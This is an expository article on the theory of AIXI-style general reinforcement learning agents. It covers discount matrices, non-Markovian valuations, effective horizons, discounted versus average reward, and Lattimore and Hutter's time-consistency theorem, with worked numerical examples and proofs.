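# Non-Markovian utility functions and the general valuation of future rewards in AIXI-style agents

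## How a general reinforcement learning agent observes, believes and values

Reinforcement learning is the part of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn, by trial and error, to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Most work in the field assumes that the agent's present situation determines the probabilities of what happens next. General reinforcement learning drops that assumption. Its best-known model is AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI considers every hypothesis about its surroundings in a very broad computable class, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It is incomputable, so nobody can run it, and it serves as a theoretical limit. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike,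 2016) works out how far from computable it is.

To find the action with the highest expected reward, the agent needs a single number for each possible stream of rewards, even though rewards arrive at every step without end. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that for tasks of unlimited length the trade-off between near and distant reward has no unique best solution, so the designer has to pick a scheme. The standard scheme adds up the rewards with geometrically shrinking weights. Some other schemes produce quite different behaviour.

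### One cycle of interaction

Time runs in discrete steps. At step $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$ to the environment, and the environment sends back a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the sequence of all actions and percepts before step $t$.

A coin game in Legg's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) is an example of this setup. In each cycle, someone tosses two coins, and before they settle the player guesses how many will land heads. The action is the guess (0, 1 or 2), the observation is the actual number of heads, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

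An environment is a rule that gives the probability $\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ of the next percept based on the whole history and the current action. With fair coins, a guess of 1 earns the reward with probability 1/2, and a guess of 0 or 2 with probability 1/4. These probabilities do not depend on the history, but the definition also covers a game in which someone swaps the coins after the player's third correct guess. The only restriction is that a percept cannot depend on actions the agent has not yet taken.

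A policy is a rule $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$ that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, from the whole history. Two examples are "always guess 1" and "count the heads so far and change the guess if the coins look biased".

The policy and environment together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each percept. Under the policy "always guess 1" with fair coins, two correct guesses in a row have probability 1 × 1/2 × 1 × 1/2 = 1/4. The model keeps agent and environment strictly separate, as Aslanides (2016) notes in *AIXIJS*, whereas a real agent would be part of the world it acts on.

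### The value of a policy

In an example from Legg, one agent finds a way to get a reward of 0.5 per step and sticks to it. Another spends 90 steps exploring, at an average reward of 0.1 per step, and then gets 1 per step from then on. The first agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 steps but trails by 500 to 919 after 1,000. If both run forever, both totals are infinite, so they can't be used to compare the agents.

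The usual remedy multiplies each reward by a weight $\gamma_t \ge 0$ that depends on its reward index $t$, the step at which it arrives, and requires the weights to have a finite sum. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, for an agent at step $k$ with history $h_{<k}$, is then

$$V^\pi_\mu(h_{<k}) = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\left[\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} \gamma_t r_t \,\middle|\, h_{<k}\right].$$

The expectation runs over all the ways the history might continue when $\pi$ and $\mu$ interact. If the rewards are bounded, the value is finite.

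With geometric weights $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, Legg's two agents have equal value when $0.5 = 0.1 + 0.9\,\gamma^{90}$, which gives $\gamma \approx 0.991$. The explorer has a higher value than the agent that settled early if and only if $\gamma$ is above this threshold.

### Planning in a known environment: AIμ

AIμ is the agent that knows the true environment $\mu$ and follows the policy with the highest value in it. It needs to plan but not to learn. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) describes its main purpose as an upper bound on how well any agent could do. AIμ knows the correct probabilities, but it may still be very uncertain about what will happen.

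AIμ finds its best action by alternating two operations: it maximises over its own actions and averages over the environment's percepts. For an interaction of two steps the optimal value is

$$\max_{a_1}\sum_{e_1}\mu(e_1\mid a_1)\Big[\gamma_1r_1+\max_{a_2}\sum_{e_2}\mu(e_2\mid a_1e_1a_2)\,\gamma_2r_2\Big].$$

For example, suppose a prize is behind one of two doors, with each door equally likely, and it stays behind the same door for both steps. Opening the right door gives a reward of 1, and opening the wrong one gives 0. The agent can instead take a guaranteed reward of 0.6 from a jar.

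The calculation starts with the second and last move. If the agent opened the left door at step 1 and got 1, its best second move is to open that door again, which is worth 1. If it got 0, its best second move is to open the right door, which is also worth 1. If it went to the jar at step 1, it has learned nothing about the doors, so a door is worth only 0.5 on average and the best second move is the jar again, which is worth 0.6.

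Averaged over the first percept, opening the left door first is worth $\tfrac12(\gamma_1+\gamma_2)+\tfrac12(0+\gamma_2)=0.5\gamma_1+\gamma_2$, and by symmetry so is opening the right one. Going to the jar first is worth $0.6\gamma_1+0.6\gamma_2$. With weights $\gamma_1=1$ and $\gamma_2=0.5$, a door is worth 1.0 and the jar 0.9, so AIμ opens a door. If the environment stays the same and only the weight on the second reward changes, to $\gamma_2=0.2$, a door is worth 0.70 and the jar 0.72, so AIμ takes from the jar.

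For an endless interaction, the same alternation runs to step $m$, and the optimal value is the limit of the result as $m$ grows. The limit exists because the sum of the weights beyond step $m$ approaches zero.

### Planning in an unknown environment: AIXI

An agent that does not know $\mu$ needs something to put in its place. AIXI uses a mixture, $\xi$, of all the environments $\nu$ in its class:

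$$\xi(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n}) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n}).$$

Here $\nu(e_{1:n}\,\|\,a_{1:n})$ is the probability that $\nu$ gives to the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_n$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$. $K(\nu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$: the length in bits of the shortest program that picks $\nu$ out of a master list of the whole class. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. After a percept $e$ arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of every $\nu$ by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$, so hypotheses that predicted $e$ well gain at the expense of those that did not. (Some of the hypotheses predict a finite stretch of history and then nothing further, a complication that matters later.)

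The agent plans as before, with $\xi$ in place of $\mu$. In the doors example, suppose the only two hypotheses are "prize on the left" and "prize on the right", and the left one has a description one bit shorter. Their relative weights are then 2/3 and 1/3. Opening the left door first is now worth $\tfrac23\gamma_1+\gamma_2$, because whatever the agent finds there rules out one hypothesis and makes the reward at step 2 certain. The $\gamma_2$ term therefore includes the value of the information. AIXI explores only when it expects what it learns to raise later rewards.

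Both hypotheses are memoryless, since "the left door gives a reward of 1" holds at every step. But the mixture's prediction for step 2 depends on what the agent did and saw at step 1. So an agent that is still learning plans with a model in which the past matters, even when the real world is memoryless.

AIXI is optimal only on average. Genewein and colleagues explain that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this weighting of environments, but AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. How reassuring this is depends on the weighting, and Leike shows that unlucky or adversarial choices make the agent misbehave drastically.

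### What the Markov assumptions buy

Most of reinforcement learning uses a narrower setting, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states that the agent can see, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. How the agent got to $s$ doesn't affect what happens next. A reward that depends only on the current state and action (or the current transition) is a Markov reward.

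Add geometric discounting, under which a reward $d$ steps away has weight $\gamma^d$, and the optimal value satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

Counting the delay from now instead of from step 1 divides every weight by the same constant, so it does not affect which action is best. The fair-coin game has effectively one state, and the best guess earns 1/2 on average, so $V^*=\tfrac12+\gamma V^*$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the expected discounted sum of all future rewards is 5.

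MDPs are convenient because each state has one value, no matter when or how the agent reaches it. A finite MDP therefore gives as many equations as unknowns, and an optimal policy is a lookup table from states to actions. Legg also derives a Bellman equation for arbitrary environments, but it has one unknown for every history, and no history ever repeats. In the coin game, each cycle has nine possible outcomes (three guesses times three head counts), so there are about 3.5 billion possible histories after ten cycles.

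Making the best action depend only on the current state also requires geometric weights. Under most other weights by reward index, the trade-off between the next reward and later ones changes over time, so the best action in the same state can differ between step 5 and step 500.

### Three things called "non-Markovian"

The environment, the reward and the valuation can each depend on the past, and "non-Markovian" may refer to any of the three. An example with one small machine is enough to distinguish them.

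An agent gets two presses on a machine with two buttons. The steady button gives a reward of 1 or 2 with equal probability. The bold button gives 2 with probability 0.8 and otherwise 0. Each reward is independent of everything before it, and the agent sees only the rewards. An agent that maximises the expected sum $r_1+r_2$ presses bold twice, because the expected reward per press is 1.6 for bold and 1.5 for steady. It does not need to remember the first reward to choose the second press.

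Suppose we add a lamp that lights at step 2 if and only if the agent pressed the steady button at step 1. A first payout of 2 can come from either button, so the latest percept and the current action no longer determine the probabilities for the next observation, which makes the environment non-Markovian. The payouts are unchanged, and the agent still maximises their sum. This label depends on how we define the state, since, as Aslanides notes, one can always restore the Markov property by including enough history in a hidden state.

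Now suppose the machine has no lamp but doubles the second payout if the agent presses the same button twice. The reward then depends on an earlier action, though the agent still just adds up its rewards. In AIXI's formalism the reward is part of the percept, so strictly this is also an environment with memory. The distinction between a history-dependent reward and an environment with memory is meaningful when one function governs the states and another the rewards, as in an MDP.

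**A non-Markovian valuation.** Restore the original machine and change only the objective: the agent now maximises the expected value of $\min(r_1,r_2)$, the worse of its two payouts. At step 2 its prospects are these:

| First payout | Expected minimum if it presses steady | Expected minimum if it presses bold | Better press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | either |
| 1 | 1 | 0.8 | steady |
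| 2 | 1.5 | 1.6 | bold |

After a payout of 1, a second payout of 2 is no better than a second payout of 1, so the agent does best to press steady, which guarantees at least 1. After a payout of 2, it does better to gamble by pressing bold. Both cases can occur because the agent starts with steady, which is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1.6 = 1.3, against 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 for bold. It then chooses its second action based on $r_1$.

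The machine's payouts depend only on the current button, so all the dependence on the past comes from how the agent values the pair of rewards. A weighted sum could not produce this dependence here, because once $r_1$ has arrived, $\gamma_1r_1$ adds the same amount to both options and does not affect the comparison. A valuation can also depend on time without depending on past rewards, as with the doors, where changing $\gamma_2$ was enough to change the first move.

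### From geometric weights to utilities on histories

Standard AIXI already copes with environments and rewards that have memory. Hutter's 2007 introduction to the theory, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, sets up even the known-environment case so that actions and perceptions may depend on arbitrary past events. The valuation is where the standard model stays narrow, and one can loosen it by degrees:

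| Valuation | What the agent at time $k$ maximises in expectation |
| --- | --- |
| Geometric weights | $\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma^{t}r_t$ |
| Arbitrary weights by reward index | $\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma_t r_t$ |
| Weights that change with the agent's age | $\sum_{t\ge k}d^k_t r_t$ |
| Utility on whole histories | $u(a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots)$ |

The value formula above already allows an arbitrary weight for each reward index. In the age-dependent version, which Lamont and colleagues take from earlier work by Lattimore and Hutter, the agent has a separate list of weights $d^k$, called a discount vector, for each time $k$ at which it decides. Together these vectors form a discount matrix. The weight of the reward due at step 100, relative to neighbouring rewards, can then be different when the agent decides at step 1 and when it decides at step 90.

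A utility function on whole histories need not be a sum of rewards. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) define a version of AIXI that maximises the expectation of a function $u$ of the whole history, subject to a continuity condition. The percepts need not contain rewards. They object that the original AIXI models only agents that maximise an external reward signal. The objective $\min(r_1,r_2)$ is a utility of this kind, and so is any sum of rewards with fixed weights. Weights that change with the agent's age fit less well, because a single $u$ gives complete histories a fixed ranking, whereas an agent whose weights change may reverse its ranking of two histories between step 1 and step 90.

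## Weighting future rewards by their position in time

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, define the value of a policy $\pi$ at step $k$ as the sum of its expected rewards, weighted by the agent's discount vector $d^k$ for that step:

$$V^\pi_\mu(h_{<k})=\sum_{t=k}^{\infty} d^k_t\;\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu\left[r_t\mid h_{<k}\right].$$

Each entry lies between 0 and 1, and at least one entry with $t\ge k$ must be positive, since otherwise the agent would be indifferent between all its policies. Only the proportions within a vector matter, so doubling every entry doubles the value of every policy but doesn't change how the policies rank.

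The vectors for successive steps are the columns of the discount matrix. For example, an agent could weight its next three rewards 1, 0.2 and 0.04 at step 1, and 1, 0.9 and 0.81 at step 50. Lattimore and Hutter compare this to people becoming less short-sighted as they age.

The economist Paul Samuelson's 1937 model is narrower. It has a single list of weights $d_0,d_1,d_2,\dots$, and an agent at step $k$ gives the reward $r_t$ the weight $d_{t-k}$. In this scheme, called a sliding discount, the weight depends only on the delay $t-k$, so each column of the matrix is the previous column moved down by one place.

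Suppose an agent cares only about the reward $r_{100}$. With a discount matrix, it can put all its weight on $r_{100}$ at every step up to 100. The closest it can get with a sliding discount is to put all its weight on the reward 99 steps away, which is $r_{100}$ at step 1 but $r_{101}$ at step 2, so it never reaches the reward it is working for.

### The standard weightings

| Weighting | Weight $d^k_t$ for $t\ge k$ | Parameter |
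| --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric | $\gamma^t$ | $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 |
| Hyperbolic | $1/(1+\kappa(t-k))$ | $\kappa>0$ |
| Power | $t^{-\beta}$ | $\beta>1$ |
| Constant horizon | 1 if $t-k<H$, otherwise 0 | number of steps $H$ |
| Fixed lifetime | 1 if $t\le m$, otherwise 0 | last step $m$ |
| No discounting | 1 | none |

One justification for the usual geometric weights is that they describe an agent that dies with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and does not care what happens after its death. They also model a fixed interest rate. Counting time from the present instead of from step 1 only rescales the weights, so they are also a sliding discount.

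Economists often use hyperbolic weights to explain why people change their minds about waiting. With $\kappa=1$, the weights at delays of 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4. Delaying a reward by one step halves its weight if it was due immediately, but reduces it by only about 1% if it was due in 99 steps.

Power weights have a similar shape, but with time counted from the agent's first step instead of from the present. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) recommends them, particularly with $\beta=2$. With that value, the next reward has a quarter of the current one's weight at step 1 and $(100/101)^2$, or about 98%, of it at step 100. A power-weighted agent therefore grows more patient over time, whereas a hyperbolic agent with $\kappa=1$ is as impatient at step 100 as it was at step 1.

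An agent with a constant horizon cares equally about the next $H$ rewards and not at all about anything later. Game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead work this way. An agent with a fixed lifetime cares about every reward up to step $m$, so its window shrinks as it ages. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the designer has to know the lifetime in advance, and that it makes no sense to ask how such an agent behaves in the long run. (Of the sliding weightings with a finite sum, only the geometric one always keeps an agent to its original plans, as the next section shows.)

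### Weights that skip rewards

The definition does not require weights to fall steadily or to be positive at every step. Suppose $d^k_t=\gamma^t$ when $t$ is even and 0 when $t$ is odd, where the factor $\gamma^t$ keeps the weighted sum of rewards finite. Suppose also that a machine yields a reward of 1 at each step, except during occasional maintenance steps, when it yields 0. An agent with these weights does all the maintenance on odd-numbered steps, because the rewards it loses then have zero weight.

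Suppose only the reward at step 100 counts, so that $d^k_{100}=1$ and every other weight is 0. In the coin-guessing game, this agent gains no utility from getting its first 99 guesses right. It still watches the coins, because 99 tosses of a pair provide a lot of evidence about whether they are biased, and its 100th guess depends on that. After step 100, all the remaining weights are 0, so every policy is equally good. Strictly, Lattimore and Hutter's definition excludes such a vector from step 101 onwards, and the fixed-lifetime vector after step $m$ for the same reason.

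Both agents weight rewards by time in a way that no choice of $\gamma$ could reproduce, but the value they give a reward doesn't depend on what came before it. For example, the agent that counts only reward 100 can't prefer that this reward be higher than reward 99, because that preference requires a utility function on histories.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The effective horizon measures an agent's farsightedness in steps. Hutter defines it as the smallest number of steps $h$ such that the rewards from step $k+h$ onwards carry at most half of the total remaining weight:

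$$h_k=\min\Big\{h\ge 0:\ \sum_{t\ge k+h} d^k_t\ \le\ \tfrac12\sum_{t\ge k} d^k_t\Big\}.$$

For geometric weights, the share of the weight that lies $h$ or more steps ahead is $\gamma^h$, whatever the agent's age. This share falls to 1/2 at $h=\ln 2/\ln(1/\gamma)$, which rounds up to 14 steps for $\gamma=0.95$.

For power weights, the total weight from step $k$ onwards is roughly $k^{1-\beta}/(\beta-1)$, so the share that lies $h$ or more steps ahead is about $\left(\frac{k+h}{k}\right)^{1-\beta}$. Setting this equal to 1/2 gives

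$$h_k\approx k\left(2^{1/(\beta-1)}-1\right).$$

The horizon equals the agent's age when $\beta=2$, three times its age when $\beta=1.5$, and about 0.4 times its age when $\beta=3$. Hutter often works with the weights $\frac{1}{t(t+1)}$, which behave like $t^{-2}$ but have simpler sums. Because $\frac{1}{t(t+1)}=\frac1t-\frac1{t+1}$, the weights from step $k$ onwards sum to $1/k$, so the horizon is exactly $k$.

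| Weighting | Horizon at step 10 | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric, $\gamma=0.95$ | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Constant horizon, $H=20$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Hyperbolic with squared denominator, $\kappa=0.01$ | about 100 | about 100 | about 100 |
| Fixed lifetime, $m=1000$ | 496 | 451 | 1 |
| Only reward 100 | 91 | 1 | none |
| $1/(t(t+1))$ | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| $1/(t\ln^2 t)$ | about 90 | about 9,900 | about 999,000 |

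A power weighting has a longer tail than its half-weight mark suggests. At step 100, the geometric agent in the table must look 90 steps ahead to cover 99% of the remaining weight, while the agent with weights $1/(t(t+1))$ must look 9,900 steps ahead.

Hutter favors power weights because they don't require choosing a time scale in advance. Any fixed horizon is too short for some task. Five moves, for example, are enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. He also notes that people aged $k$ rarely plan more than about $k$ years ahead. For the main theoretical argument, which concerns learning, Hutter cites results on slot machines with unknown payouts. They show that, for any $\gamma<1$, an agent that plans perfectly by its own beliefs can settle on a worse machine forever.

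A small example shows how this happens. One lever always pays 0.5. A second lever pays either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent gives the good case a probability of 1%. A single pull settles which it is. Trying the second lever at step $s$ costs 0.5 at that step with probability 99%, and gains 0.5 at every step from $s$ onwards with probability 1%. In discounted terms the net gain is

$$0.5\left[0.01\sum_{t\ge s}\gamma_t-0.99\,\gamma_s\right],$$

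where $\gamma_t$ is the weight on reward $t$. With geometric weights and $\gamma=0.95$, the sum is 20 times $\gamma_s$, so the bracket is $(0.2-0.99)\gamma_s$. This is negative at every step, and the agent never tries the second lever, even in a world where it pays 1. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$ the sum is $s+1$ times $\gamma_s$, so the gain is positive once $s$ exceeds 98. The agent waits longer than that, because the cost of a try keeps falling relative to what it could gain, and the best moment turns out to be step 196 or 197 (the two tie exactly). A geometric agent with $\gamma$ above about 0.99 would also try the lever, but a prior probability smaller than 1% would stop that agent too.

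### Why the weights should have a finite sum

When rewards are bounded and the weights have a finite sum, values are finite. Lattimore and Hutter show that if the agent also has finitely many actions and observations, every environment has a best policy.

In the table of standard weightings, no discounting and hyperbolic weights both have infinite sums. The hyperbolic sum grows very slowly, so with $\kappa=1$, a million steps of reward 1 are worth only about 14.4. Lattimore and Hutter mention a common way to make it finite, which is to raise the denominator to a power $\beta>1$. The weights still depend only on the delay, so the horizon is constant and the agent does not become more farsighted with age.

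The alternative is to restrict the environment. When the weights have an infinite sum, Lattimore and Hutter assume that, for every policy, the expected value of future rewards goes to zero as time passes. This requires rewards to become small or rare fast enough.

This assumption is slightly too weak, as an example from Hutter's paper shows. An agent receives a single reward of $\frac{k-1}{k}$, where $k$ is the step at which it first chooses action $b$. Without discounting, choosing $b$ at step 10 is worth 0.9 and choosing it at step 100 is worth 0.99. Waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever is worth 0, so there is no best policy. Lattimore and Hutter's condition still holds for each policy taken separately, because a policy earns nothing after it first chooses $b$, and nothing at all if it never does. Guaranteeing a best policy requires assuming that the most *any* policy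 could still earn goes to zero over time. Here it does not, because an agent that has not yet chosen $b$ can still earn almost 1.

The problem disappears when the weights have a finite sum. An agent with geometric discounting and $\gamma=0.95$ chooses $b$ at step 5, and an agent with weights $1/(t(t+1))$ chooses it at step 2.

### Letting the environment carry the time preference

Following an approach he developed with Hutter, Legg uses no discount vector. He observes that discounting keeps the sum of rewards finite and expresses a preference about when rewards arrive. The definition of the environment can serve both purposes instead. Legg considers only environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and the agent maximises the expected total.

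The coin game in its usual form is not in this class, since a player who keeps guessing right would collect 1 per cycle forever. Versions that pay $2^{-t}$ or $1/(t(t+1))$ for a correct guess in cycle $t$ are in the class, because the payouts in each add up to at most 1. The coins behave identically in these two versions, but the rewards are spread differently over time. In the first, every cycle offers half of the remaining prize money, while in the second, half of what remains at cycle 100 lies at least 100 cycles ahead. Legg argues that the class covers every possible time preference because it contains every computable environment with this bound.

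Legg wanted to define a measure of machine intelligence. The measure adds up an agent's expected reward over all computable environments in the class and gives simpler environments more weight. A discount vector would have added a free parameter, and the ranking of agents would have depended on which vector was chosen.

Lattimore and Hutter call this approach elegant and accept that it allows much more complex preferences than a discount matrix does. For example, how fast the payouts shrink can depend on what the agent has done. They reply that an explicit matrix lets whoever controls the agent directly adjust how short-sighted it is. In Legg's setting, a designer who wants a more patient agent has to change the payouts, and an agent that does not know its environment has to learn from experience how quickly they shrink. Limiting the total reward also does not ensure that a best policy exists.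 The environment with the reward of $\frac{k-1}{k}$ has no best policy, yet it belongs to Legg's class because it never pays more than 1 in total. The lack of a best policy is not a problem for measuring intelligence, which needs only a finite value for each agent, but it is a problem for defining an optimal agent this way.

### When discounted and average reward agree

Another way to avoid infinite sums is to take the average reward per step, $U_m=\frac1m(r_1+\dots+r_m)$, and let $m$ grow. This needs no weights, but the rewards in any finite stretch of time don't affect the limit, so an agent can waste its first million steps without lowering its value.

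Hutter's paper compares this average with the discounted value, which he divides by the remaining weight so that it stays between 0 and 1:

$$V_k=\frac{1}{\Gamma_k}\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma_t r_t,\qquad \Gamma_k=\sum_{t\ge k}\gamma_t.$$

The average $U_m$ covers the rewards from the first step to step $m$, while the discounted value $V_k$ covers those from step $k$ onward. Hutter proves that for any sequence of rewards between 0 and 1, and any weights that never increase and have a finite sum, $U_m$ and $V_k$ have the same limit if both converge. He proves this for deterministic environments and says that the main theorems extend to probabilistic ones.

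Whether both limits exist depends on how the agent's horizon compares with its age. Suppose rewards come in runs that get one step longer each time: 1, then 0, 0, then 1, 1, 1, then 0, 0, 0, 0, and so on. The average reward converges to 1/2. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the discounted value also converges to 1/2, because the horizon grows faster than the runs and covers more and more of them. With geometric weights, the horizon stays fixed while the runs keep getting longer. At the start of a long run, almost all the weight falls within that run, so $V_k$ swings forever between values near 1 and near 0.

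If each run is twice as long as the one before, the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and 2/3, and so does the discounted value with weights $1/(t(t+1))$. But with weights $1/(t\ln^2t)$, the horizon grows roughly as the square of the agent's age, which is enough to smooth out these runs, and the discounted value converges to 1/2.

Hutter's general result uses what he calls the quasi-horizon, $\Gamma_k/\gamma_k$, which is closely related to the effective horizon. If the quasi-horizon grows at least in proportion to $k$, the discounted value has a limit whenever the average does. If it grows at most in proportion to $k$, the average has a limit whenever the discounted value does. He shows that neither growth condition can be relaxed for non-increasing weights. Power weights satisfy both conditions, so with them one limit exists exactly when the other does.

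The proof of the first implication shows where the condition comes from. Hutter rewrites $V_k$ as a combination of the averages $U_{k-1},U_k,U_{k+1},\dots$ and finds that if all of these are within $\varepsilon$ of some number $\alpha$, then

$$|V_k-\alpha|\le\left(1+\frac{2k\gamma_k}{\Gamma_k}\right)\varepsilon.$$

For weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the fraction $k\gamma_k/\Gamma_k$ is $\frac{k}{k+1}$, so the error is always below $3\varepsilon$. For geometric weights, the fraction is $(1-\gamma)k$, which grows without limit, so the bound eventually gives no information about the error.

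Requiring that weights never increase rules out an agent that counts only even-numbered rewards. If every odd-numbered reward is 1 and every even-numbered one is 0, the average is 1/2 but this agent's discounted value is always 0. Making the weights vary smoothly does not guarantee that the discounted value matches the average either. Hutter constructs weights that rise and fall in ever longer waves, with neighbouring weights becoming almost equal. Under these weights, the runs that lengthen by one step have a discounted value of $\frac12-\frac1\pi$, or about 0.18.

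These theorems compare two ways of scoring the same stream of rewards, so they don't show that an agent maximising one score would act like an agent maximising the other.

### A learning method that needs a short horizon

AIXI's definition works with any weights that have a finite sum, since the agent plans with an explicit model of its environment. The choice of weights matters more for AIQI, the agent described in Kim and Lee's *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026). AIQI learns to predict its own discounted reward over the next $H$ steps, given the history and a candidate action, without modeling the environment or planning. It does this by weighing many possible predictors against one another, as AIXI does with environments. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, but with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random instead.

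Kim and Lee prove that, with probability 1, AIQI eventually stays within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best achievable value, assuming that the correct predictor of its own future rewards is among those it considers. The main proof uses geometric weights, and the settings depend heavily on $\gamma$. Under their formulas, for a tolerance of 0.1 and $\gamma=0.9$, AIQI can take at most one random action per 1,000 steps on average and must predict 66 steps of reward. For $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is one random action per 10,000 steps, and AIQI must predict 917 steps of reward.

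The result also holds for other weights $\gamma_t$ that depend on the reward's index $t$, if the ratio $\gamma_{t+1}/\gamma_t$ eventually stays below some number $\lambda<1$. Such weights shrink at least as fast as some geometric sequence, so the effective horizon stays below a fixed limit. In the formulas, $\lambda$ then replaces $\gamma$.

Power weights fail this condition for every $\beta$, because the ratio $\left(\frac{t}{t+1}\right)^{\beta}$ approaches 1 and so eventually exceeds any $\lambda$ below 1. With $\beta=2$, it passes 0.99 at step 199 and 0.999 at step 1,999. Rewording the condition would not help, because AIQI can check a prediction only after the $H$ steps are over, so $H$ has to be a fixed, finite number. With weights $1/(t(t+1))$, the next 66 rewards carry half of the remaining weight when the agent is 66 steps old, but only 1% when it is 6,534 steps old. An AIQI that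 predicts 66 steps of reward would by then ignore the other 99%. A version whose $H$ grew with age would have to wait longer and longer to check its predictions, and Kim and Lee's proof does not cover it.

The condition also excludes some weights that cause no such trouble. If only even-numbered rewards count, with weights $\gamma^t$, the ratio's denominator is zero at every odd step, but with $\gamma=0.95$ the effective horizon never exceeds 14 steps.

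## Which weightings keep an agent to its plans

Many people would rather receive 110 dollars in 31 days than 100 dollars in 30 days. Thirty days later, when the choice is between 100 dollars today and 110 dollars tomorrow, they take the 100. Lattimore and Hutter use this example to introduce time inconsistency, in which an agent changes its plan without learning anything new.

Hyperbolic weights produce this reversal. With $\kappa=1$ per day, a payment $n$ days away has weight $1/(1+n)$, which gives these values:

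| Day of the decision | 100 dollars on day 30 | 110 dollars on day 31 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 0 | 100/31 ≈ 3.23 | 110/32 ≈ 3.44 |
| Day 21 | 100/10 = 10 | 110/11 = 10 |
| Day 30 | 100 | 110/2 = 55 |

Before day 21, the agent plans to wait for the later payment. The two payments tie on day 21, and after that the agent prefers the 100 dollars. For an agent with geometric weights, the later payment is worth $1.1\gamma$ times as much as the earlier one on every day up to day 30. This agent keeps to its plan, which is to wait if $\gamma$ is above 10/11 (about 0.909) and to take the 100 dollars if $\gamma$ is lower.

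### What it means to keep to a plan

Write $V^\pi_{d}(h_{<t})$ for the value of policy $\pi$ after history $h_{<t}$, calculated with the weights in the vector $d$. A discount matrix is time-consistent if, in every environment,

$$\arg\max_\pi V^\pi_{d^j}(h_{<t})=\arg\max_\pi V^\pi_{d^k}(h_{<t})\qquad\text{for all } j<k\le t \text{ and all } h_{<t}.$$

In words, whatever has happened by step $t$, the vectors from steps $j$ and $k$ pick out the same best policies from there on. (The definition covers only environments in which best policies exist.)

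A policy gives an action for every possible history, so a plan in this sense already includes what to do after each surprise. In the example with the prize behind one of two doors, an agent that opens the left door, finds nothing and then opens the right one has kept to its plan. The same goes for AIXI, which plans with its mixture $\xi$ as if it were a single environment and so can change its beliefs completely without changing its plan. (This ignores the hypotheses that stop predicting.)

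Consistency must hold in every environment, so it depends only on the weights. A matrix is inconsistent if two of its vectors disagree in any environment, even one the agent never encounters.

### The test for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, prove that a discount matrix is time-consistent if and only if, for every step $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k>0$ such that

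$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

Each later vector must therefore be a positive multiple of the first on the rewards still to come. The weights on past rewards do not matter.

One direction is short. Suppose the condition holds and the agent has reached a history $h_{<t}$ with $t\ge k$. Only rewards from step $t$ onwards remain, so

$$V^\pi_{d^k}(h_{<t})=\sum_{i\ge t}\alpha_k\,d^1_i\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\mu[r_i\mid h_{<t}]=\alpha_k\,V^\pi_{d^1}(h_{<t}).$$

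The common factor $\alpha_k$ doesn't affect how the policies rank, so $d^k$ and $d^1$ have the same best policies. Any two later vectors also have the same best policies as each other, since each has the same ones as $d^1$.

For the other direction, we assume that the matrix is time-consistent and pick any step $k$. We use environments in which the agent makes one choice, at step $k$, and receives at most one nonzero reward.

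Consistency requires $d^1$ and $d^k$ to be zero at the same steps $t\ge k$. To see why, consider an agent that chooses between a reward of 1 at one such step $t$ and no reward. If one vector gave step $t$ a positive weight and the other gave it zero weight, taking the reward would be the only best choice under the first vector, but both choices would be equally good under the second. The sets of best policies would then differ, which contradicts consistency.

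Now suppose that $d^k$ is not a multiple of $d^1$ from step $k$ onwards. Then there are two steps $t_1<t_2$, with positive weights in both vectors, for which the ratios

$$\frac{d^1_{t_2}}{d^1_{t_1}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{d^k_{t_2}}{d^k_{t_1}}$$

are different. Let $r$ be the number halfway between them, and offer the agent a reward of $r$ at step $t_1$ or a reward of 1 at step $t_2$. Under either vector the earlier reward is better exactly when $r$ is greater than that vector's ratio. Since $r$ lies above one ratio and below the other, the two vectors recommend opposite choices, which again contradicts consistency. (If $r$ is greater than 1, dividing both rewards by $r$ keeps them between 0 and 1 and doesn't affect the comparison.) So all the ratios agree, and $d^k$ is a positive multiple of $d^1$ on the remaining steps.

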